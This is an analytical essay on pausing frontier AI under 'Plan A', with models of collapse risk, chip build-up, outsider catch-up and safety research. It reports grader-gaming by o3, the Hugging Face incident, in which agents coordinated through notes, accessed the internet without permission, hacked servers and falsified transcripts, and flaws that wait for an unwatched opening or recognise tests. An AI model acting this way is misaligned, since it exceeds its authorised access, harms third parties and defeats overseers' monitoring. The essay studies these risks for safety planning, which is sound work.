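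Højmark and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, studied a flaw that ordinary tests can't reveal. A model trained with a grader, an automatic process that scores its output, may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. A model of either kind behaves the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One set said the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores what the grader rewards, the two copies should either behave much alike or follow the leaders' preference.

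They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though not equally in every set. Reading the reasoning would have caught only part of this. In separate tests, the two versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at pleasing it in 39 to 42 percent.

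These models had received no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to products in use. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which may have affected both copies. A model that tries to please its grader is not necessarily planning a catastrophe. Højmark and colleagues argue that the danger lies in situations where nobody is grading the model, or where grading no longer has any power over it. Still, the size of the effect shows that a model can look honest for a reason that would not last.

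Developers' published risk reports rely partly on such tests. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses alignment and loss of control separately and states the key assumptions behind its conclusions about loss of control. It finds that AI research as a whole has not accelerated significantly and that people are still involved in the parts AI is automating. According to Dragan and Popa, Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

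Anthropic (2025) published an early report of this kind on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4, and had an outside group review it. The company finished the report on 26 October 2025, using evidence up to 20 August. In August 2026 it had to disclose the unmonitored agents described above. An assessment can be careful about everything its writers observed and still be too favourable if the problems are in unmonitored runs.

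### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo cited the break-in to 80,000 Hours as a real loss of control. A month later, OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed accounts that correct his version in three ways. Hundreds of agents took part, they were mostly trying to find out how their test's automatic scorer worked, and it was OpenAI that told Hugging Face the agents were involved.

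The behaviour began in training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent that lacked a file left a note for other agents on 12 May, on an internal service for installing software. OpenAI had intended these agents to work separately. Others found the note and began leaving their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet during runs where OpenAI had not allowed access. An internal team noticed some of this around then, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how much it mattered.

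A second warning came on 27 June. OpenAI reports that a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which models tried to exploit software flaws, and that the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity took down the internal service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its evaluations on 7 July, and a day later agents had a new message board.

Two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research examined what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within four hours they had found a general way to produce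 the required answers by cheating (Greenblatt, 2026). They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they kept looking for ways to fool it.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. None of this could have improved their scores, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the answers they already had. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first note, and the company connected the two events the next day.

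Kokotajlo's description is fair for the runs involved. For several days, hundreds of agents did things that nobody had asked for or knew about. But OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening, and they were trying to pass a test, not to escape human control permanently. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". There was another that month. A day before OpenAI revealed its part in the break-in, it described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

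Little of the misbehaviour was well hidden. Agents wrote in their reasoning that an action was probably unauthorised, then took it. A few refused to take part. Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts in the investigation. Most of these falsifications were trials that were easy to notice. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

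So a leading developer missed misaligned behaviour for weeks even though the agents described it in plain words. A system that conceals its aims would surely be harder to catch, though this incident is not direct evidence about such a system. The setup in which developers test a model also affects what they find. When OpenAI later gave the models the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A tester who had examined only that setup would have badly underestimated the danger inside the company.

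OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigation covered. The three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, which they read largely with the help of AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, and the only account of that is OpenAI's own, which is unflattering to the company.

### Staff concern about unreleased models

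OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack. By November, some employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic thought that more models should stay inside the companies, or not exist at all. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control even in internal tests.

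Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training stronger models. Some thought the problem could be fixed. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make the model safe.

The report's sources are anonymous and express fears, not measurements, so we can't get a value for q from the report. But it suggests that people who have seen the strongest models would put q well above zero. Anthropic's reply is also right about a hold. Keeping a flawed model inside the company protects customers, but it may leave the model with access to the code, computers and research that its successors will depend on.

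### What quiet years would show

A hold gives developers time to examine a model with tools that did not exist when they built it. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Højmark and colleagues published their test of it 15 months later, when newer models had replaced it. During a hold, their results would have applied to a model still in use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI knew what to look for and improved its monitors by running them on old transcripts.

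Another of Cheng's examples is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when it came out because the test for that ability did not exist yet. Most models seem to lack it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found little such control across leading models and presents this as reassurance that people can learn from what the models write. If a held model lacks the ability and nobody retrains it, its reasoning should stay informative for the whole hold.

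Years without trouble are also evidence that a model is aligned. They would be a change from the present, since METR has recorded 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. If flaws usually come out like this, a model that ran for years with no such incidents would probably be sound.

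How much safer people should feel after years without incident depends on how a flawed system would behave during them. Kokotajlo worries about failures that become obvious only when it is too late to correct them. A system that behaved well until it had an opportunity to misbehave without being stopped, such as control of enough computers or weapons that nobody could switch it off, would have the same quiet record as a sound one. The table starts from a 10 percent chance that the system is flawed.

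| How a flawed system behaves | Chance it is flawed after five quiet years | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Does grave harm at 30% a year | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Half of flawed systems do so, half wait for an opening | 6.4% | 5.5% |
| Always waits for an opening | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the first five years rule out most of the impatient flaws, and the next five rule out few more. The chance never falls below about 5.3 percent, however long the quiet lasts, because almost all the remaining flaws are patient.

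Developers could test for a flawed system that waits for a chance to misbehave by staging such a chance, but models often recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised a choice between the grader and the user as a test and picked the answer they expected the testers to want. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being flawed in this way, and that a flawed system would recognise a staged chance 80 percent of the time and behave well, but otherwise misbehave. Passing one test would lower the chance that the system is flawed only to 8.2 percent. Passing ten would lower it to 1.2 percent if the tests were independent, but they are unlikely to be, since a system that recognises one staged chance will probably recognise others like it.

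Real opportunities for a misaligned system to cause harm would become more common during the hold, as people gave the systems more work and checked less of it. A patient flaw, which causes harm only when such an opportunity arises, could therefore add almost nothing to the hazard in the early years and much more later. The best opportunity might come at the end of the hold, because the held systems would then be helping to train more capable ones. If half of all flaws are patient, a planner who assumes that none are would enter that step, after ten years without an incident, underestimating the chance of a flaw by a factor of ten.

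## Why a hold that collapses late can be worse than one that collapses early

A hold may end before anyone is ready, because a government leaves the agreement or a company secretly breaks it. AI development then restarts from the held level, and it goes faster than before if factories have kept making chips and researchers have kept finding better algorithms, because developers can suddenly use all of them. A longer hold gives chips and algorithms more time to build up.

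### Unused chips and algorithms

In his Forethought critique of Plan A, Tom Davidson argues that a late collapse can be worse than an early one. Plan A pauses software progress around 2030 but lets computing power keep growing, and Davidson compares the unused resources to dry tinder. In an intelligence explosion, more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise in computing power makes the explosion about five times as fast.

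In the scenario, computing power grows about fivefold a year until around 2034 and then by roughly 60 percent a year. Davidson rounds this to a hundredfold rise by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold rise makes the explosion five times as fast, so it would be 25 times as fast by 2033 and about 600 times as fast by 2040. The table uses the unrounded growth rates and assumes an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030.

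| Collapse at the start of | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2031 | 5 | 3 | 4 months |
| 2033 | 130 | 29 | 12 days |
| 2035 | 1,000 | 125 | 3 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

By Davidson's figures, most of the loss in reaction time comes early. A collapse in 2033 would leave over eleven months less to react than one in 2030, while a collapse in 2040 would leave only about two days less than one in 2035. The figures are therefore a stronger argument against letting chips pile up in the early 2030s than against the long hold that follows. Kokotajlo expects a smaller build-up. Rodriguez and Cox report that he told 80,000 Hours developers might restart the race with 10 to 100 times as much computing power, which would make the explosion 5 to 25 times as fast.

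Unused algorithms also build up during a hold, and a cheat could almost instantly start using every method that the international consortium had banned. Many better algorithms may still be undiscovered. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI automates AI research, which would be 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. If the banned methods made AI training ten times more efficient, a cheat would gain about a year of progress at once.

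The build-up could also make a collapse more likely. During the 2030s, more companies and countries acquire enough chips for a very fast intelligence explosion. Davidson warns that any one of them could secretly reach superintelligence within a week, so a government that feared this might act first. The race would also be closer, because Plan A lets China nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and algorithms. Davidson worries that China might win, and the leader would have less time to spend on safety.

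### Destroying the data centres

Plan A would make the build-up reversible. If the deal fails, Kokotajlo wants governments to destroy the data centres built after it was made, so that everyone returns roughly to where they started. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada on the same terms. If either government caught the other cheating, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

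Davidson doubts that inspectors would detect cheating quickly enough. An intelligence explosion that takes days could be over before they were sure what they had found. Even if they interrupted it, the cheater might already have copied the new model weights and algorithms to another site. Cheaters could also have millions of expert-level AIs search for weaknesses in the monitoring, so he proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to help with this.

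The attack would also have to be quick, because a cheating government might disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and fly in troops to defend the data centres. Davidson suggests keeping that government's forces out of the host country and the surrounding region. A third power catching up, such as Europe, would complicate this further. Europe might have to put some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so neither the US nor China could destroy all of them alone. China and Europe could also cheat together.

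He worries most that governments might not carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. By the same reasoning, China would spare American data centres because the United States would destroy China's in return, but Plan A requires China to attack. The exchange would also leave China relatively weaker. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but it would have a tenth as much if only the chips that both countries keep in storage survived.

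The threat also becomes less believable as the hold goes on. By the late 2030s, chip factories and robots could quickly rebuild whatever an attack destroyed, so the attack would have to destroy them too. Davidson thinks this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. A president might accept losing a few years' worth of data centres in 2031, but would be much less likely to accept the larger loss in 2039.

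Davidson suggests a possible remedy, which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. This prevents hesitation but makes false alarms much more dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres already invite surprise attacks, seizure and rapid destruction during a false alarm. If an automatic system had a 0.5 percent chance each year of attacking by mistake, the chance over a ten-year hold would be about 5 percent.

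A reader replied to Forethought that good enough verification of computing power would solve most of these problems. Verification could solve slow detection, but it would not make a government willing to destroy its own economy.

### Limiting hardware first

Davidson would rather begin by stopping the construction of chip factories and data centres, and let capability rise slowly through better software. With fewer chips, the explosion after a collapse would be slower. Governments could still switch to adding hardware later if software progress turned out too dangerous. Switching the other way would mean destroying valuable data centres, which few governments would want to do.

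Davidson acknowledges that his proposal has drawbacks. Capability gained by adding computing power is probably safer, because developers can run very large models that reason in readable text. Better software might instead produce smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read. New software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. He suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale and designing software that runs badly on other people's chips. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall, and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either.

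Readers of Forethought objected that software progress is less predictable than growth in computing power, since somebody might discover a way for AI to learn from far less data. Software progress is also harder to govern, because officials would have to agree on which ideas are dangerous, while computing power is relatively easy to count.

These objections apply to a plan that lets capability rise. A hold at a fixed level needs neither kind of progress, so the case for limiting hardware is stronger. The main drawback is that limiting hardware would slow safety research, since the chips that would speed up an intelligence explosion could also run AI researchers who work on alignment.

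### How much speed matters

A faster explosion is not always much more dangerous. Davidson notes that if the explosion was already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly increase the risk. The added danger is greatest if a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion and the risk of extinction would have been only 10 percent, because the additional chips could then cause an explosion. This possibility deserves some weight, since Forethought puts the chance that software progress keeps accelerating after its initial jump at only about 60 percent.

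Davidson's figures probably also exaggerate how short an explosion could become. A reader of the Forethought critique on the forum LessWrong objected that some steps take time however many chips are available. More computing power does not speed up an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. Suppose that 5 percent of a year-long explosion, or 18 days, is such waiting. The explosion would then take 32 days instead of 15 at 25 times the speed, and 19 days instead of 14 hours at 625 times. The build-up between 2033 and 2040 would make much less difference, although a month would still be far less time than a year.

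If alignment research progresses steadily during a hold, developers will know more about how to make a system safe by the time the hold collapses, and that knowledge could outweigh the danger of developing AI faster. Developers also don't have to go as fast as their chips allow, though a race would push them to.

An invented example shows how these effects might combine. Suppose the risk after a collapse starts at 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7 (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Each fivefold increase in speed doubles the odds, and research lowers them at a rate of 25 percent a year if all of it remains useful in a race.

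| Collapse at the start of | Risk if no research helps | Risk if half of it helps | Risk if all of it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2033 | 65% | 56% | 46% |
| 2034 | 75% | 64% | 52% |
| 2035 | 77% | 65% | 50% |
| 2040 | 87% | 66% | 36% |

In every column, a collapse in 2040 is worse than one in 2030, but how much worse varies widely. If all the research helps, the most dangerous time for a collapse is around 2034, when the growth of computing power slows. After that, further research lowers the risk faster than additional chips raise it.

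Some of the research would probably stop being useful. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that safety measures take time as well as money, and that aligning a superintelligence is probably impossible if developers move as fast as they can. A company that knew how to make its system safe might still skip the necessary steps if it expected a rival to finish within days.

### The yearly cost of a possible collapse

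The possibility of a collapse adds risk to each year of the hold, equal to the chance of a collapse that year multiplied by the extra risk it would bring. If an orderly exit carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a collapse carries 60 percent, a collapse adds 50 percentage points. At a 5 percent yearly chance of collapse, each year of the hold adds 2.5 percentage points of risk, even if the AI systems are perfectly safe.

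This cost fits into the stopping condition from Binder's model. Let b be the yearly rate of collapse, x the risk after one, r the risk of an orderly exit and k the rate at which research lowers r. Another year of research removes about kr of risk, while a possible collapse costs b(x − r). If nothing else goes wrong during the hold, waiting should stop when r has fallen to

r* = bx/(b + k).

With b at 5 percent, x at 60 percent and k at 25 percent, r* is 10 percent. At that point, research lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points a year, and the chance of collapse adds an expected 2.5 points a year. If the starting risk is 30 percent, the planner should wait 4.4 years.

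According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal will break down or suffer serious damage in its first decade. At a constant rate, that is about 6.5 percent a year, or 28 percent over five years. The rate of full collapse should be lower, because a damaged agreement may still do some good.

Past treaties are only a rough guide to how often such agreements collapse. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the example of the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which fell apart after thirty years. An agreement with an average life of thirty years would have a yearly collapse rate of 3.3 percent. One family of treaties is very little evidence, and an AI agreement would restrict a technology that both governments expect to be enormously valuable.

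The table gives the best wait for these rates, keeping the starting risk at 30 percent and k at 25 percent a year.

| Yearly rate of collapse | Best wait if risk after a collapse is 30% | If it is 60% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 8.6 years | 5.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 5% | 7.2 years | 4.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 6.5% | 6.3 years | 3.5 years | 1.9 years |

If a hold has a 6.5 percent chance of collapsing each year, five years is too short if a collapse is no more dangerous than the original race, but too long if it doubles the danger. Planners can make a longer hold worthwhile by making the agreement more stable or by limiting the damage when it fails.

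The risk of collapse could also change over time. A ten-year agreement would have to survive at least two American presidential elections. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but does not give it a reason to keep them as its relative power changes. But better monitoring might make cheating harder, and governments might come to trust an agreement that had worked for several years.

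According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project recommends a plan that keeps moving forward, rather than a complete shutdown, because it expects a shutdown agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for. If an agreement is likely to fail eventually, an orderly exit before it does could be safer than waiting for the last improvements in alignment.

Bostrom takes a similar view of short pauses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and a brief pause leaves little time for chips to accumulate. At Plan A's early growth rate, one of his 3.6-month pauses would make a later explosion about 1.4 times as fast, and a 1.3-year pause would make it about four times as fast. A three-year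 pause with chips accumulating at the same rate would make it 29 times as fast.

### Outsiders who reach the held level

A pause can also do harm if it restrains only the developers who obey it. Even without theft, outsiders can train their own model to the held level, and they need less computing power to do so as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing power needed falls 216-fold in three years. A model that took 100,000 chips to train would then take fewer than 500 of the same chips for the same length of time.

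The trend would probably slow under a hold. Ho and colleagues measured it during a race, when companies had strong reasons to find better algorithms and had more computing power each year to test them. Plan A reduces the incentive to do such research and restricts it. But academics and small companies would still have ideas, and some safety research would make training more efficient as a side effect. The table shows how far the required computing power would fall if only part of the trend continued, measured on a logarithmic scale.

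| Share of the trend that continues | After three years | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216-fold | 7,800-fold | 60 million-fold |
| Half | 15-fold | 88-fold | 7,800-fold |
| A quarter | 3.8-fold | 9.4-fold | 88-fold |
| A tenth | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 6-fold |

A ten-year hold would need to stop most of this progress to keep outsiders far behind. If even a quarter of it continued, a training run that once needed 100,000 chips would need about 1,100.

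Not every improvement would reach outsiders. New designs are easy to copy from a paper, while very large collections of training data are not. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* makes rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak:

- about 67 percent if companies publish nearly all their research, as Plan A recommends
- about 47 percent if researchers work inside secure sites but can come and go
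- about 14 percent if they may not leave or send information out

The group still recommends publication, because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects and wants outside experts to be able to check safety claims. Its main defence against leaks is to stop companies from developing dangerous new algorithms.

This defence can work as well as strict secrecy. If progress continued at half its trend rate and 14 percent of it leaked, outsiders would need 3.5 times less computing power after ten years. If it continued at a tenth of the trend rate and 67 percent leaked, they would need 3.3 times less. But if governments published the research and failed to slow it further, so that progress continued at half the trend rate and 67 percent leaked, outsiders would need about 400 times less.

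Secret projects would also need chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 percent missing. If reaching the held level took 5 percent of the world's chips when the hold began, a government that controlled all the missing chips would need a 3.3-fold improvement in efficiency to reach it. That would take eight months if efficiency kept improving at the full trend rate and the government's project had access to all the improvements, 2.7 years at a quarter of that rate, and 6.7 years at a tenth. In practice the missing chips would be scattered among many owners, which would slow such a project.

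In its scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10 percent chance of winning, because it would have to advance fast enough while staying hidden. It concludes that China would have no reason to try. A reader of its blog objected that China might sign the agreement and cheat anyway, because slowing the United States would be useful even if the secret project failed. That motive makes an attempt more likely, even though the chance of success stays the same. Even an unsuccessful attempt could end the hold if the United States discovered it and left the agreement. The later that happened, the more unused chips and algorithms both countries would have.

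## How far safety research can lower the risk during the hold

Developers can use the chips that build up during a hold for safety research, which may make the running systems safer as well as the next ones. The yearly hazard would then fall as the hold went on, and a long hold would add much less risk than a constant rate implies. This is the best reply to the hazard argument, and Gan has worked it out in the most detail.

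### A stock of safety knowledge

Gan models a laboratory on its way from AI that fully automates software engineering to top-expert-dominating AI, the level at which Plan A's long hold begins. In the main scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, with 45 percent going to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

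Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. At any moment, the hazard rate is

(state hazard + transition hazard) × e^(−S).

The state hazard comes from running the current model, and the transition hazard comes from training a stronger one. The terms in brackets give the hazards if nobody knew anything about safety, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards. The formula covers only a permanent loss of human control through misalignment, so it leaves out theft, insiders and ordinary accidents.

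During a pause the transition hazard is zero. The state hazard continues but shrinks as S grows.

Extra computing power speeds up learning, with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because developers learn from the models they already run. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety research.

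| Use of computing power during a pause | Speed of learning | Time for the hazard to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to customers | 0.5 | 16 months |
| 5 percent to safety, as at full speed | 1 | 8 months |
| Capability research's share moved to safety | 2.2 | 3.7 months |
| Everything to safety | 2.7 | 2.9 months |

A laboratory that keeps serving customers during the hold could at best match the 3.7 months, because the fastest rate requires it to stop selling its models.

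### What a pause costs

Let w be the hazard rate when a pause begins and m the monthly growth of S. After t months the rate has fallen to we^(−mt). Adding this up over a pause of δ months gives a cumulative hazard of

w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m.

As the pause gets longer, e^(−mδ) shrinks towards zero, so even an endless pause adds a total risk of at most w/m, the same as 1/m months at the starting rate. If w is 1 percent a month and the hazard halves every 2.9 months, m is about 0.24 and the total is at most about 4 percent, however long the pause lasts. If the hazard stayed at 1 percent a month, the chance of catastrophe within ten years would be 70 percent.

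| Time for a hazard of 1% a month to halve | Chance of catastrophe within one year | Within five years | Within ten years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 months | 7% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 years | 10% | 25% | 28% | 29% |
| 5 years | 11% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Never | 11% | 45% | 70% | Certain |

The limit on the total assumes that every halving takes the same time, but later halvings may take longer if researchers fix the easiest problems first. Suppose the first halving takes 2.9 months and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The total then has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, reaching 9 percent after five years and 10 percent after ten. This is still far below the 70 percent that a constant rate would give.

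Developers also have to apply new knowledge to the systems that are already running. They can apply some of it through better monitoring, but correcting a model's aims usually means retraining it. Retraining may introduce new flaws, and a strict hold forbids it.

A long hold can improve the chance of success if safety research lowers the hazard quickly enough. In the worked example above, with a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, the best wait was 2.4 years, and a ten-year hold cut the chance of success from 70 percent with no wait to 59 percent. If research lowers that hazard by 25 percent a year, the same rate as the transition risk, the chance of success is 79 percent after five years and 81 percent after ten, and further waiting never reduces it. But if the hazard starts at 10 percent a year and falls at the same rate, the best wait is about nine months, and a very long hold leaves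 a 67 percent chance of success.

Making the running systems safer can also make it worth waiting for slow research on the next ones. When research lowered the transition risk by only 10 percent a year, any wait under a constant hazard of 5 percent a year reduced the chance of success. If the running hazard instead starts at 5 percent and falls at a rate of 50 percent a year, a ten-year hold raises the chance of success from 70 to 81 percent.

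### Where the halving time comes from

Gan derived the 2.9 months from two judgments by the AI Futures Project. The group put the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats the capped case as a 12-month pause at the very start, with computing power that doesn't grow and 5 percent of it going to safety.

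A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk to 0.511. The wait itself adds only 0.018, because the model that runs during this early pause is not very dangerous. Research has to account for the rest of the difference, which requires S to grow by 0.086 a month, so that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all computing power into safety raises the growth of S to 0.236 a month, which gives the 2.9 months.

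A different judgment about the pause greatly changes the answer. In Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the growth of S ranges from 0.060 to 0.117 a month, depending on this judgment. By the same arithmetic, the lower rate corresponds to a 50 percent risk after the pause and the higher rate to 30 percent. At the usual safety share, the hazard would take 12 months to halve at the lower rate and 6 months at the higher one. Treating a system of risk caps as a simple pause is also a large simplification, which Gan acknowledges by calling it a modelling assumption.

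### Learning first

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a deadline. The ceiling is 4.9 percent a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, close to a cap the AI Futures Project has suggested. Under the deadline, no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could catch up in about that time.

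Without any safety knowledge, running top-expert-dominating AI would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, high enough to make a catastrophe likely within weeks. That is 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. This takes 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to safety. The laboratory has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's fitted value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

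Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and keeps capability constant. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

This keeps both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 69 percent of its fitted value. At that minimum, called the productivity bound, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. At the fitted value, the risk is 2 percent.

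Customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose all the value of the first two years but only 13 percent of the value over five, because the services become far more valuable towards the end. If a regulator could be sure of the fitted productivity, another version would need only 7.5 months of learning first. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and an 8 percent risk would remain. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling regardless, though a company that sold nothing for two and a half years might struggle to buy the chips.

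The policy also depends on the build-up of chips that Davidson compares to dry tinder. If the laboratory abandoned the plan after its year of learning, it could put four times as much computing power into capability research. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would make an intelligence explosion about 2.6 times as fast.

The 8 percent excludes Plan A's long hold, because Gan stops counting once the laboratory reaches top-expert-dominating AI, but his figures can be extended to cover it. At the productivity bound, running the finished model carries a hazard of about 2.5 percent a month. If developers then hold, move computing power from capabilities to safety and keep serving customers, w/m is 0.19. The hold itself carries a 17 percent risk, almost all of it in the first two or three years, which raises the total from 8 to about 24 percent. At the fitted productivity, the hold adds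 less than 2 percent.

When safety research is weak, the ceiling itself adds risk. If research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, a laboratory that slows down just enough to obey the ceiling finishes 52 months late, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 75 percent at full speed to 95 percent. The hazard argument applies here within Gan's own model, because the laboratory spends years close to the permitted hazard while learning little. Gan adjusts the hazards in this comparison to keep the risk at full speed at 75 percent. Without that adjustment, catastrophe is almost certain with or without the ceiling.

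The absolute level of risk matters less to whether the two promises are feasible. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent and lowered the ceiling in proportion. The laboratory still needed at least 57 percent of the fitted productivity, and 69 percent for learn-then-replay.

### When a late pause raises the risk

Each month of a pause adds w to the cumulative hazard and removes about mA, where A is the hazard still ahead. A pause therefore lowers total risk only if A is greater than w/m, the total hazard an endless pause would add. Whether a pause lowers risk does not depend on how long it lasts, because research lowers the hazard of waiting and the hazard ahead in the same proportion.

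At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002 a month, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. By month 16, A has fallen to 0.91 and w has risen to 0.088. With the usual safety share, w/m is then 1.02, so a pause would do more harm than good. Pausing stops being worthwhile at month 15.9 with that share, at month 16.7 if the computing power used for capability research moves to safety, and at month 14.8 if all computing power goes to customers.

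Plan A's long hold would begin at month 18, later than any of these dates, so the model, taken literally, counts against it. But A reaches zero at month 18 only because Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends then, for example because top-expert-dominating AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. That assumption doesn't fit Plan A, where the step to superintelligence is still to come.

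Suppose that step carries a 30 percent risk, which makes A 0.36. At the productivity bound, with computing power moved from capability work to safety research, a hold lowers the total risk if the running hazard is below about 4.6 percent a month. After learn-then-replay, the hazard is about 2.5 percent a month, so the hold helps. After development at full speed, the hazard is about 60 percent a month even at the fitted productivity, and the laboratory has waited too long to pause there safely.

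A later pause can be better than an early one if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge becomes outdated. Gan compares 12-month pauses in which the computing power used for capability research moves to safety research. If productivity stays constant and all knowledge remains useful, pausing at once is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If productivity triples and half of the knowledge is lost by the end, the best pause begins after 9.2 months and cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause. Either change alone makes almost no difference to the result.

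A pause can help even when safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because the laboratory resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the dangerous levels. If the pause begins after month 12.8, it raises the risk instead. The benefit depends on the assumption that doubling the speed of development no more than doubles the transition hazard per month. That might not hold for a very fast restart, which is Davidson's concern.

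### What alignment research does not reduce

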